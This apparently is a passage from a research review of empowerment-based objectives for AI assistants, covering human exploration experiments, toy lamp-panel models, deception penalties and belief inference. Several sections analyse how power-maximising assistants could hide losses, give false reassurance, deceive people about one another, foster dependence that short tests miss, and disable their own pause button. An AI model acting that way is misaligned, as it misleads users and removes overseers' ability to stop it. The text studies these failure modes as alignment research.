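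Adults and children with higher experienced empowerment reached more of the game's milestones. The variety of situations that players visited also correlated with this progress in both groups. The empowerment measure adds up values over every situation a player has experienced, so anyone who explores widely for any reason will tend to score higher. The correlations therefore don't show that players were trying to gain empowerment. Lidayan and colleagues also didn't compare players with an artificial agent trained to seek empowerment, because training one required too much computation.

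Children tried as many new things as adults but achieved less. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the children had less accurate expectations about which actions would work. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, which compares children and adults in the game Little Alchemy, also considers whether differences in prior experience and assumptions affect how they explore.

### Star machines and crib mobiles

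Experimenters can also show people how something works and then see which kinds of control they prefer. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines make stars. The first always made the same size. The second made a small, medium or large star depending on the slot used, and the third made a random size. Only the second lets the user choose the size, so it has the highest empowerment.

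When the task was to make an extra small star, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose the correct new slot on this machine, compared with 33% expected from guessing. This shows they had learned how the machine worked, but it is weak evidence that they valued empowerment for its own sake, since they needed that machine to complete the task. The better test was which machine they would keep to play with. Among adults, 59% chose the one with the highest empowerment. The children divided almost evenly among the three machines, with 31% choosing the highest-empowerment one.

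The paper also describes older experiments with babies. When researchers tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile, three-month-olds learned to kick to make it move. In similar experiments, babies kept going while only glancing at the result to check that it still worked. They smiled and cooed when their movements caused the effect, but not when the same effect happened regardless of what they did. Babies apparently enjoy control they can detect long before they can describe it.

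In all these experiments, people's evidence about what they could control was accurate. The star machines behaved as the demonstration suggested, and the mobile moved with the foot. Subjective and objective empowerment therefore agreed, so the results can't show which one people were seeking. An experimenter could make the two differ with a machine that looks controllable during the demonstration but then produces random sizes. People would presumably choose it at first. If they kept choosing it after discovering that the sizes were random, that would show they weren't seeking control.

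The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who co-authored the Crafter and star-machine papers, has also studied how an agent decides what to include in its model. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) define representational empowerment as control over one's own internal representations instead of over the outside world. An agent keeps a library of reusable pieces for building models, and scores each new piece by how much it would improve the agent's future ability to model and plan. In simulations, representational empowerment contributed more than exploration did to recovering an environment's structure and reusing knowledge in later tasks, and the benefits disappeared when Dai and colleagues removed the score. Unlike the other measures, representational empowerment gives an agent a reason to add a missing option to its model. An assistant might use something similar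 to decide which unfamiliar option to explain first, but it would need to know what the person's library already contained.

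## What would an assistant do to raise each measure?

An assistant that can talk to people can change their beliefs as well as their options. Objective empowerment doesn't depend on the person's beliefs, so an assistant that maximises it has no reason to explain anything. Subjective empowerment and effective power do depend on beliefs, but they give the assistant different reasons to tell the truth, keep quiet or lie.

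### A dead panel, with and without a spare

A simpler lamp panel has one button and one lamp. The person can press the button once or not at all. The lamp ends up lit or dark, and either outcome is a possible goal. A working panel gives 1 bit of empowerment and a dead one gives 0.

In the first case, the panel is dead and nothing else can light the lamp, but the person thinks the panel works. Subjective empowerment is 1 bit and objective empowerment is 0. Effective power is also 0 bits, because the lamp stays dark whether the person wants it lit or dark. If the assistant tells the person that the panel is dead, subjective empowerment falls to 0 and the other two measures stay at 0.

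In the second case, a working button for the same lamp is across the room. The person knows about it but uses the nearer button, which is dead. Subjective and objective empowerment are both 1 bit, since the lamp can be lit or left dark. Effective power is still 0, because the person presses the dead button when they want light. Once the assistant tells them that the nearer button is dead, they walk across the room to use the other one. Effective power rises to 1 bit, and the other two measures don't change.

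The table adds repairs and lies to these two cases. All values are in bits, before and after the assistant acts.

| What the assistant does | Subjective empowerment | Objective empowerment | Effective power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs a dead panel that the person thinks is working | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Repairs a panel that the person knows is dead, and doesn't mention it | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
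| Reveals that the panel is dead, with no spare | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Reveals that the panel is dead, with a working spare | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Falsely says that a dead panel works again, with no spare | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Falsely says that a dead panel works again, with a working spare | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 |

An assistant that maximises objective empowerment will repair things but has no reason to tell anybody. One that maximises subjective empowerment has no reason to repair a panel the person already believes works, and if a panel breaks and there is no spare, it preserves 1 bit of subjective empowerment by hiding the loss.

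Effective power does best here, but it gives the assistant no reason to be honest about a loss the person can do nothing about. Such cases are probably rarer than the example suggests. A person who knows the panel is dead could call an electrician, and a calculation that covered more than one press would include that option.

### False reassurance

Belief-state empowerment has a similar weakness. In the earlier example of a panel with two buttons and a hidden switch, suppose the person thinks straight and crossed wiring are equally likely. If the assistant tells them it is either one and they believe it, their empowerment rises from 0 to 1 bit, so the assistant doesn't need to look at the switch. The earlier result that information never lowers expected empowerment doesn't rule this out, because it averages over all the news the person might receive, and here the assistant chooses the news.

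People respond to imaginary controls. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes an experiment that gave users buttons that supposedly regulated their social media content intelligently. This illusory control increased users' feelings of control and their trust in the system.

There is also evidence that people approve of assistants that mislead them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. By that definition, false reassurance disempowers a person, however much control they feel. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality.

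In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that someone had adopted a false belief. Conversations with such signs got a thumbs-up more often than average, and the people in them mostly went on believing what they had adopted. Ratings were well below average where people had acted on the assistant's words against their own values, partly because expressions of regret were among the signs used to find such cases.

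The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more honest answer. Approval also differs from subjective empowerment. But a false belief can raise either score, and the person giving the score can't see that anything is wrong.

One remedy is to count only beliefs that the person formed from honest evidence. That would exclude beliefs based on the lies in the table, but an assistant can mislead without lying. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, points out that selective disclosure can change a person's decisions even when every disclosed fact is true.

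Suppose the assistant has ten genuine but blurred photographs of the switch, each of which is right seven times in ten. The switch looks straight in five of them and crossed in the other five. If the assistant shows a person all ten, the person stays at 50/50 and has an empowerment of 0 bits. If it shows only the five in which the switch looks straight, and the person doesn't account for the selection, they become 98.6% sure that the switch is straight and their empowerment rises to 0.89 bits.

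A stricter rule would score the belief the person would hold after seeing everything the assistant has seen. The score would then no longer depend on what the person had actually seen, so the assistant couldn't raise it by choosing which photographs to show, or by showing any at all. Using the lower of this score and the original one would restore some reason to inform people without rewarding selective choice of photographs.

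Another remedy is to penalise the gap between belief and truth. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, built such a penalty and trained a language model with it. In their main test, the model plays a seller who wants a buyer to come and see a house with five features. A second language model reports what the buyer believes about each feature. The penalty, called belief misalignment, is

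(distance from the truth at the end − distance from the truth at the start) / number of messages from the seller

The distance is the sum of the errors over all the features. The one-button panel has a single feature, whether the panel works. With one message, the penalty is +1 for false reassurance, −1 for telling the truth about a dead panel, and 0 for silence. An assistant that maximised subjective empowerment minus λ times this penalty would therefore tell the listener that the panel is dead whenever λ was above 1. Because the penalty depends on what the listener ends up believing, it also covers misleading selections of true facts.

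Training brought the average misalignment down to 0.11, from 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model. The seller's average task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. Abdulhai and colleagues say that performance didn't suffer significantly, and scores did vary a lot between dialogues, but one would expect honesty to lower the reward when the task is to persuade a buyer.

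The buyers in the experiment were language models, so the researchers could ask about their beliefs at any time, and the researchers had written the list of true features themselves. A real assistant would have neither advantage and would have to use its own model in place of the truth, so this penalty has the same weakness as the one Heitzig and Potham propose for people's beliefs about one another.

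### Menus, confirmation and commitments

Heitzig and Potham worked out what an assistant would do to raise their 2026 version of effective power in several small situations, and compared this with what an assistant that maximises channel capacity would do. In these situations the person makes mistakes or is unsure what the assistant will do, so the results show what the assistant gains by taking these limits into account.

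In one of them the assistant decides how many options, k, to put on a menu. Each option leads to a different outcome, and each outcome is a possible goal. The person chooses the option they want with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β is their carefulness, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. More options mean more goals but also more mistakes. Effective power is highest at about

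k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

where ζ is the preference for reliability. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has 19 options and gives 2.40 bits. Two options give 0.86 bits and a hundred give 1.51.

According to Heitzig and Potham, a capacity maximiser would offer as many options as possible. This is true if the channel starts at the person's action, since k distinct outcomes always give log₂ k bits. If the channel started at the person's intention, slips would count as noise, and the capacity would peak at nine options for the same β. The difference between the two assistants therefore depends partly on where we choose to start the channel.

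Nineteen options may also be too many, since the person gets what they wanted from that menu only 53% of the time. With ζ = 2, the success rate at the best menu size is always a little over half, however careful the person is. Raising ζ to 3 cuts the best menu to nine or ten options and raises the success rate to about 70%. The model assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting, so it leaves out the help people get from categories or a sensible order.

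The confirmation result concerns a person who wants the assistant to do A or B and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time. The assistant commits to acting only after k matching answers in a row, which are the order itself and k − 1 confirmations. If the answers don't all match, the process starts again. Each answer takes one time step, and γ is the person's discount for delay. The person's capability for either goal is

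C = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ[1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ])

The numerator is the discounted chance that all k answers are right. The expression in square brackets is the chance of having to start again. For an error rate of 10% and γ = 0.99, the formula gives:

| Matching answers required | Chance that the assistant ends up doing the wrong thing | Capability, C | Effective power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.891 | 0.67 bits |
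| 2 | 1.2% | 0.964 | 0.89 bits |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.958 | 0.88 bits |

The assistant therefore asks for confirmation once. A second confirmation would prevent a few more mistakes, but the delay would outweigh this benefit. With an error rate of 20%, it would ask twice. At very high error rates, the best number of confirmations falls again because the person too often fails to confirm a correct order. The derivation assumes that the assistant cares only about the person's power at the moment it chooses k.

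A capacity maximiser has no reason to ask for confirmation, because its measure doesn't account for mistaken orders. Heitzig and Potham add that a maximiser using a discounted capacity, like the measure Myers and colleagues use, would obey at once. Confirmation helps with slips but not with false beliefs. Someone who is sure the crossed panel is straight will confirm the wrong button every time the assistant asks, unless the question mentions which lamp will light.

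The third result is about promises. It assumes that the assistant can bindingly commit to a course of action before a perfectly rational person acts, and that the person thinks anything the assistant hasn't ruled out might happen. Heitzig and Potham prove that an assistant which always takes the best action does at least as well, and usually better, if it commits to what it would have done anyway. The commitment gives the person a correct belief about what the assistant will do, so the person can plan at least as well as before.

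The proof doesn't depend on the worst-case assumption that Heitzig and Potham made in 2025. They say a capacity maximiser would have no reason to commit because it wouldn't model the person's beliefs. The example of the two unlabelled buttons is consistent with this, since each button already starts a different task and labels wouldn't increase the capacity.

Most plans are too complicated to state in full, so Heitzig and Potham also consider an assistant with a fixed number of buttons to label. It would sort the possible goals into one group per button, find a plan that serves each group well, and put that plan on the group's button. Telling the person truthfully what the buttons do increases what they can actually do.

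### False expectations and dependence

Correct beliefs don't always raise people's effective power. Heitzig and Potham expect that their assistant might give people false beliefs about one another when correct beliefs would make them less successful. They don't derive this hypothesis, but their earlier example of two people who can cooperate or defect shows how it could happen.

In that example, false beliefs led both people to cooperate, which gave each a 3/4 chance of success. If the assistant told each that the other was going to cooperate, each would see an advantage in defecting. Both would then defect, and their chances would drop to 1/6. In a stable arrangement where both have correct beliefs and behave alike, each cooperates 40% of the time and succeeds half the time. Compared with that arrangement, the false beliefs raise each person's chance of success from 1/2 to 3/4, so an assistant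 that maximises their power has a reason to maintain those beliefs.

The penalty Heitzig and Potham suggest would discourage this. They don't say how heavy it should be, and with a small enough weight the assistant would still score higher by deceiving both people. The penalty also covers only beliefs about other people's behaviour, so it wouldn't apply to a lie about the panel.

Effective power can also miss a loss that builds up slowly. It is calculated from what the assistant actually plans to do, so a person who can light the lamp only by asking a helpful assistant still scores 1 bit. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies an adviser that can only send messages. With probability ε the person does what the message says, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to

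next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and nothing fades, ten messages take a fully independent person to ε = 0.65. The example in the paper is someone who starts by checking an assistant's driving directions, stops because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone.

Oberman measures the person's power by what they could still guarantee if the adviser sent the worst possible messages. On the one-button panel, a person with ε = 0.65 can guarantee the outcome they want only 35% of the time, even if every message so far has been helpful. This measure would reflect a growing dependence on the adviser that effective power does not capture.

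If the adviser's reward is the person's approval in each round, building reliance increases its total reward only when the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the best strategy builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen, so testing the adviser in short sessions would miss the problem. Oberman proves that an outside cap on ε limits how much of the guarantee the person can lose, and that resetting the adviser's influence often enough removes the incentive to build it. Neither the cap nor the resetting restores what the person has already lost.

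An assistant that has made itself indispensable also has more reason to resist being paused. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the person has more power while the assistant is running than while it is paused. When both levels of power are large, the assistant leaves its pause button working only if the chance of being paused at each step, multiplied by the power the person would lose, in bits, is less than about 1. If pausing would reduce the person's power by 10 bits, the assistant disables the button once that chance exceeds roughly one in ten. It usually disables a button that would destroy it.

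Heitzig and Potham suggest that the assistant assume a small chance, at every step, that it will stop working or start reducing people's power. This would give it a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

They also suggest using the measure as a constraint. The assistant would pursue some other aim, such as helping its user, but take only actions that kept people's long-term power from declining. It would then have no reason to keep raising a flawed score, but the choice of measure would still matter. A rule that subjective empowerment must not fall would forbid the assistant to tell anyone that their panel was dead. A rule about effective power would allow it to tell the truth, but also to give false reassurance when there was no spare. If the panel broke by itself, there might be no permitted action, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such constraints can be impossible to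 satisfy.

### Withholding information to help

In the cases so far, the assistant conceals things because its measure counts the wrong thing. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that concealment can also be the best policy for an assistant that wants exactly what the person wants.

In one model, a person and an assistant share a reward function, but only the person knows what it favours. Each receives their own partial observations of the world. An assistant's action interferes with the person's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward but given the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if you could produce the second by blurring or deleting parts of the first, without knowing the true state.

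In the main example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package. Only some of them are compatible with the other software on the machine. The assistant knows which, but it can only remove versions from the list. The person then installs one version, and both receive a reward of 1 if it is compatible and 0 otherwise. If four versions are available and only one is compatible, the person succeeds one time in four with the full list. If the assistant removes the other three, the person always succeeds.

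Taken alone, the act of removing entries destroys information. But a person who knows the assistant's rule can infer that the remaining versions are compatible, which they couldn't learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that when interference is judged by the whole policy in this way, some optimal solution never interferes. They use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the policy can also keep well-calibrated beliefs.

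The assistant no longer has this reason to interfere if it has no private information or can tell the person what it knows. Emmons and colleagues caution that real explanations take time and sometimes fail, which the proof doesn't account for. In another example, the assistant installs software on a machine that doesn't record errors. The best policy is to turn on error recording so that the person finds out if the installation failed.

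They find two other reasons to interfere. One is to learn what the person wants. An assistant could make two similar computers look very different, see which one the person picks, and use that information later. It doesn't need to do this if the person can state their preferences.

The other is that people make mistakes. Suppose a command has two possible settings. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. A full manual reveals which setting is better and what it is worth. A short summary reveals only which is better, so the person expects that setting to be worth 4 on average. People are more careful when more is at stake, so suppose the person chooses the better setting with probability eˣ / (eˣ + 1) when they expect it to be worth x. They get 3.93 on average with the summary but 3.86 with the manual, because they are less careful when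 they learn that the better setting is worth only 1.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopper choosing among five products, with an assistant that could hide products and could know facts that the shopper didn't. When the assistant knew nothing extra, each product it hid lowered the reward. Hiding products became more beneficial as the assistant knew more. If the shopper chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which meant it made the choice itself.

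These assistants maximise a shared reward, so the results don't transfer directly to empowerment. Unlike them, an assistant that maximises effective power never tries to find out which goal the person has.

The software list example carries over to effective power if the two goals are "a compatible version is installed" and "an incompatible version is installed". With the full list, a person who can't tell the versions apart has a 1/4 chance of achieving the first goal and a 3/4 chance of achieving the second, so their effective power is −0.68 bits. Removing the incompatible versions raises it to 0 bits, and labelling the versions raises it to 1 bit. An assistant that maximises effective power would therefore label the versions if it could, and otherwise remove the incompatible ones. An assistant that maximises objective empowerment would leave the list alone, because objective empowerment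 is 1 bit for the full list and 0 for the filtered one.

The manual example also applies here. If the values 1 and 7 are replaced with chances of 1/7 and 1 of reaching a goal, and β is 7 in Heitzig and Potham's model of behaviour, the person succeeds 56.1% of the time with the summary and 55.2% with the manual. The gain is tiny and depends on the assumed β. Like the assistant in the shopping simulation, one that thought people were more careless than they are could hide options from people who would have chosen well.

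## Can a person's model of the world be inferred well enough?

Carelessness is only one of the things that an assistant can misjudge about a person. At the lamp panel with a hidden switch, the assistant would have to learn:

- what the person believes about the state, meaning which way they think the switch is set and how sure they are
- what they believe about the rules, such as what each button does under each setting, or whether there is a switch at all
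- which options they know about, such as pressing both buttons at once
- how they update, meaning how far a glimpse of the switch or an unexpected lamp would change their mind.

For a single press, measuring belief-state empowerment requires knowing only what the person believes about the switch, while measuring effective power requires knowing everything that affects what they will do. *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) gives the example of someone searching for a herd of animals with a camera drone. The pilot uses one internal model to work out from the picture where the drone is, and another to predict what pushing the joystick will do. A mistake in either can send the drone the wrong way, and someone watching from the ground may be unable to tell which model was wrong.

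### Working backwards from actions

Planning starts with beliefs and goals and ends with an action. Inverse planning starts with the action and looks for beliefs and goals that would make it sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed this in 2009 as an account of how people understand one another, and in 2011 they extended it to infer beliefs and desires together. The calculation goes like this:

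1. List the possible combinations of goal and belief, and give each a starting probability.
2. For each combination, work out how likely a person with that goal and belief would be to take each action, allowing for slips.
3. When the person acts, multiply each combination's probability by the probability it gave to that action.
4. Rescale so that the probabilities add up to one, update the beliefs in each combination for anything the person has just seen, and repeat.

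If the goal g and the belief b stay fixed, the result is

P(g, b | a₁…aₙ) ∝ P(g, b) × P(a₁ | g, b) × … × P(aₙ | g, b)

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) has a fuller version, in which the state and the beliefs change over time. The paper assumes that the agent always knows the true state, so only the observer has anything to learn. This makes the calculation manageable, but it excludes people who don't know the true state, for whom belief-relative measures were designed. Without the assumption, the list of possibilities gets longer. Two goals and two possible beliefs about the wiring make four combinations, but two goals, eleven degrees of confidence and five levels of carefulness make 110.

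### One press, two explanations

Suppose the assistant sees a person press the left button. It starts with even odds on which lamp they want and which wiring they think the buttons have, and it assumes people press the button they didn't intend one time in ten.

| Lamp the person wants | Wiring the person believes in | Chance of pressing left | Probability after the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Straight | 0.9 | 0.45 |
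| Right | Crossed | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Left | Crossed | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Right | Straight | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The assistant has learned which combinations of goal and belief are likely, but it still gives even odds on the goal and on the belief separately. If the person can't see the lamps, further presses don't help, because swapping the two lamps in all the person's goals and in their beliefs about the wiring would leave every press the same.

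How much this matters depends on the measure. Someone sure of either wiring has 1 bit of subjective empowerment, so the assistant can get that score right without knowing which wiring they believe in. But if the panel is actually straight, a fully careful person's individual power is 1 bit if they believe it is straight and −∞ if they believe it isn't.

Knowing the person's goal would make one belief about the wiring more probable than the other. If the person has agreed to light the left lamp and presses left, the probability that they believe in straight wiring rises to 0.9. The drawback is that they have to work on a task somebody else chose, or report their goals as they go. A single known goal also leaves open the possibility that the person might think both buttons light the left lamp. Asking them to light the right lamp as well would distinguish that belief from straight wiring.

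The assistant could also wait and watch. If the left lamp lights, a person who wanted it will probably stop, while one who wanted the right lamp will probably try the other button. Watching takes no extra effort, but it provides evidence only after the mistake, and interpreting that evidence requires some idea of how the person updates their beliefs.

The assistant could instead ask the person which lamp they think the left button lights. One honest answer would settle it, though asking interrupts them. Questions can also change the beliefs they are about. Asking which way the switch is set reveals that there is a switch, and asking whether the person has thought of pressing both buttons reveals that option.

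It is harder to infer how confident a person is than which way they think the buttons are wired. A fully careful person presses the same button whether they are 51% or 99% sure of the wiring, although their belief-state empowerment is almost zero at 51% and 0.92 bits at 99%. Slips give a little evidence of confidence, since people slip more when they see less difference between the options, but people also slip more when they are less careful. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model of behaviour, someone who is certain of the wiring and has a carefulness β of 3 presses the button that suits their goal 95% of the time. So does someone who is only 75% sure and has a β of 6. The first person's belief-state empowerment is 1 bit, and the second's is 0.19 bits.

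The assistant could tell these two apart by offering a look at the switch for a small price, because a person who is certain has no reason to pay. It would then need to know how much the price matters to the person.

### The physics that players seem to expect

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) tried to infer people's mistaken beliefs about what their actions do. A program can usually learn the real effects of actions by recording what happens after them, but there is no record of what a person expected to happen. So they used tasks with known goals and searched for a version of the physics under which the person's actions would have been close to the best available.

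For each candidate version of the person's assumed physics, the method calculated how good every action would look, assumed that people choose better-looking actions more often, and adjusted the physics until the observed actions became as probable as possible. Reddy and colleagues ran into the loophole described above. With only one task, the best explanation may be that the person expects every action to lead straight to the target. They addressed this by using several tasks, and in some tests by assuming that the person's assumed physics resembles the real physics.

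The first tests used simulated users, whose beliefs could be checked. One moved around a seven-by-seven grid with its four direction buttons scrambled. The program recovered this user's beliefs about the buttons more accurately when it saw more tasks, but they were much harder to learn when the scrambling varied from cell to cell. Another simulated user ignored inertia and thought that the arrow keys set its speed directly, and the program recovered both mistakes. It had 1,000 demonstrations of each task.

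Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites and five demonstrations per site from each player. The program compared 100 random settings of the game's physics. The players' actions made most sense in a game that ran slower than the real one. An assistant then worked out where each command would have taken the lander in the slower game, and fired whichever thruster would get it there in the real one. Players landed more often and crashed less often with this help (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

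This is good evidence that the slower game predicts what people do, but weaker evidence that they believed the game was slow. A player who knew the speed but couldn't react in time would make the same late corrections, and would also have benefited from the assistant, because the lander moved 30% more slowly with it. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people know the real physics but plan with a simpler model. An assistant can ignore the difference if it only has to predict behaviour, but not if it is deciding whether to explain something, because explaining the game's speed wouldn't help a player who reacts too slowly.

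The model was also less personal than it sounds, because each player got help based on pooled data from earlier players. The researchers checked afterwards that the player's own data led to the same model. An error that everybody shares is much easier to learn than one specific to a single person.

All of this relied on known goals. In principle the method also works without them, but Reddy and colleagues say the correct beliefs are then usually too hard to learn. In their grid world, a competing method that inferred goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than theirs. They connect this to a 2017 paper by Armstrong and Mindermann on the impossibility of deducing both preferences and rationality from behaviour.

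### How people interpret what they see

Reddy, Levine and Dragan studied beliefs about the state in *Assisted Perception* (2020). Their method, assistive state estimation, learns how a person interprets observations, then changes what they see so that their beliefs become accurate. After each round, the person says what they were trying to do, and the program looks for the way of updating beliefs that best explains their actions.

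Twelve people did four tasks. The researchers assumed they already knew how people's perception went wrong in two of them, recognising handwritten digits from a few rows of pixels and driving a simulated car with delayed video. They had to learn how it went wrong in the other two.

In a navigation task, people had to find their way around a five-by-five grid from messages such as "there is a computer directly in front of you". Reddy and colleagues had deliberately left some objects off the map they gave people, and the program did not have this information. It had to learn one number, the weight between 0 and 1 that people gave to messages about the missing objects, and it correctly found 0. People then reached their goals faster than they did without help (p < 0.01). But the researchers had to pool the participants' data here as well, because each person's data were too noisy.

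The other task was a version of Lunar Lander in which players had to keep the craft level. Here the program did learn a separate model for each person, with two numbers describing how they misread the tilt indicator. According to these models, players underestimated the tilt, so the program exaggerated the indicator by amounts that varied between people. The average tilt fell (p < 0.05). Players found it easier to tell when the lander was tilting, but their ratings of whether they could straighten it in time hardly changed (4.42 without help and 4.58 with it).

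Reddy and colleagues did not measure what the players believed, and they acknowledge that something other than more accurate beliefs could explain the better results. They could check beliefs only in simulation, where users became more confident of their true position, but in that test the program already had the correct model of the user. The amount of data is also a concern, because they used up to 10,000 episodes from a simulated user to learn a more complex model, a neural network with 32 hidden units, while each person in the navigation task supplied about ten.

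### A person who can overrule the assistant

Even an assistant that has inferred someone's beliefs correctly may not be able to act on them. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) studies a "centaur", a decision-maker that is part human and part AI. At each step the AI proposes an action, and the person either accepts it or takes a penalty to override it. The simulated person overrides if the proposal looks worse than their own choice by more than the penalty, so overrides give the AI evidence about what the person believes.

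In one simulation by Çelikok and colleagues, every move failed 10% of the time, but the simulated person believed that diagonal moves always failed and other moves failed 55% of the time. The AI narrowed down the person's beliefs within about ten steps and found diagonal moves that the person would accept. When the two models were swapped, so that the person was right and the AI was wrong, the AI learned from the person's overrides to act much as the person would have. The conditions were favourable, because the person's model always belonged to the family of models that the AI was considering.

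Another of their simulated people wants to eat at a vegan restaurant but gives in to temptation when the route passes a doughnut shop. An observer who assumed that all odd behaviour comes from false beliefs might conclude that this person doesn't know where the restaurant is.

Partial observability makes persuasion slow. In one example, a rover has to collect good rocks and leave bad ones. The AI knows that the rover's sensor works well from a distance, but the person thinks that distant readings are nearly worthless. Suppose that the readings are right 95% of the time and the person thinks they are right 55% of the time. Starting from even odds, one favourable reading makes the AI 95% sure that a rock is good, and the person 55% sure. The person needs eleven favourable readings in a row to become 90% sure. Driving to every rock, as the person originally wanted, might have been quicker.

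Çelikok and colleagues call this a trade-off between having one's actions accepted and the effort of aligning beliefs. They prove a bound on how far apart the two sets of beliefs can be after each step. Randomness in how the world changes can bring the beliefs closer, because it makes old disagreements irrelevant. The rocks never change, so only observations can bring beliefs about them closer, and that takes time. They did not test this part of the theory in experiments, but it shows why an assistant has to know how a person updates their beliefs, since the same true statement can change one person's mind and barely change another's.

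### What language models pick up from conversation

People reveal more about their beliefs when they talk to an assistant than when they press buttons. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who gets an error about a missing package and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment. The request shows what the programmer wants and that they are mistaken about the cause of the error.

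In a sample of real coding conversations, Ruan and colleagues judged about 47% of instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for what the user was trying to do. The assistants recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases.

They then built 390 test cases in which a request rests on a false belief, and used another language model to grade the answers. Given only the request and what the user had seen, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored an average of about 55 out of 100 for identifying the belief. With ten turns of earlier conversation, it scored 69. Telling the model to work out the user's beliefs before offering a solution raised the quality of its solutions by 13 points, so it had not been making full use of what it could infer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, newer models that the paper mentions but the tests did not include, might do better. On the other hand, a language model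 wrote the users' beliefs and requests, and a filter removed cases without enough clues, whereas real people may not leave enough.

*XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) includes real questions as well as synthetic ones. Its examples include people who ask how to drive in a screw with a hammer. On the programming site Stack Overflow, the best models identified the misconception in 60% of cases and human answers did so in about 80%. On related sites the figures were 63% and about 90%. The comparison favours the humans because Yerukola and colleagues found these questions by searching for threads where somebody had already pointed out this kind of problem.

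Their breakdown of the real questions helps decide what an assistant should look for. Incorrect beliefs about how something works accounted for only 10–16% of the misconceptions. In most cases, the person had fixed on the wrong approach (43–59%) or lacked a necessary concept (25–32%). Many of these are probably closer to option errors than to effect errors, and a person's actions reveal little about an option they have never thought of.

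Tracking who believes what is also still difficult. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gave language models short stories and asked them to list the characters' beliefs. The best F1 score, which penalises both missed and invented beliefs, was 62%. When the beliefs were already listed, models classified them with up to 86% accuracy. Another language model wrote most of the reference answers, after people had checked its method on 21 stories, so some of the measured errors may be disagreements between models.

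The task is easier when the subject is narrower. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to suggest misconceptions a student might have and another to rank the most likely ones. On real tutoring conversations, models trained for this task could outperform larger general ones.

Inferred beliefs still can't be checked against a correct answer. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) finds possible misconceptions about the assistant's abilities in 450 of 754 conversations, but describes them as inferences from the wording of prompts, made without access to users' actual beliefs. The paper also notes that the tools keep changing, so users have to keep revising their beliefs. An assistant would have to update its record of those beliefs just as often.

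### How far the score is off

Suppose the assistant thinks a person is 90% sure of the wiring when they are really at 50/50. It would report a belief-state empowerment of 0.53 bits instead of the correct 0. If it also assumed that beliefs held with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, it would report an individual power of 0.70 bits instead of −1.

Errors of similar size in estimating a person's confidence can change belief-state empowerment by very different amounts. Mistaking 50% for 60% adds only 0.03 bits, but mistaking 90% for 99% adds 0.39. The assistant therefore needs the most precision about people who are nearly certain, but it can learn the least from their behaviour about exactly how certain they are.

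A wrong score can also lead the assistant to help the wrong person. Suppose the assistant has time to explain the wiring to either Ann or Ben, but not both. It correctly thinks Ben is 80% sure, so explaining would raise his score by 0.72 bits. It thinks Ann is 90% sure, so it expects a gain of only 0.47 bits for her and chooses Ben. But Ann is actually only 50% sure and would have gained a full bit.

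An assistant that is unsure what a person believes should calculate the score for each possible belief and then average the scores. Suppose it gives even odds to the person being certain that the wiring is straight and being certain that it is crossed. The person has 1 bit either way, but if the assistant averages the two beliefs first, it gets 50/50 and a score of 0 bits.

Ruan and colleagues have some evidence on what happens when the belief model is badly wrong. They gave language models either the correct description of a user's beliefs and background or one taken at random from another user. The correct description generally improved the solutions, but the wrong one made them worse on average than giving no description, for every language model tested.

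### When the person's concepts have no counterpart

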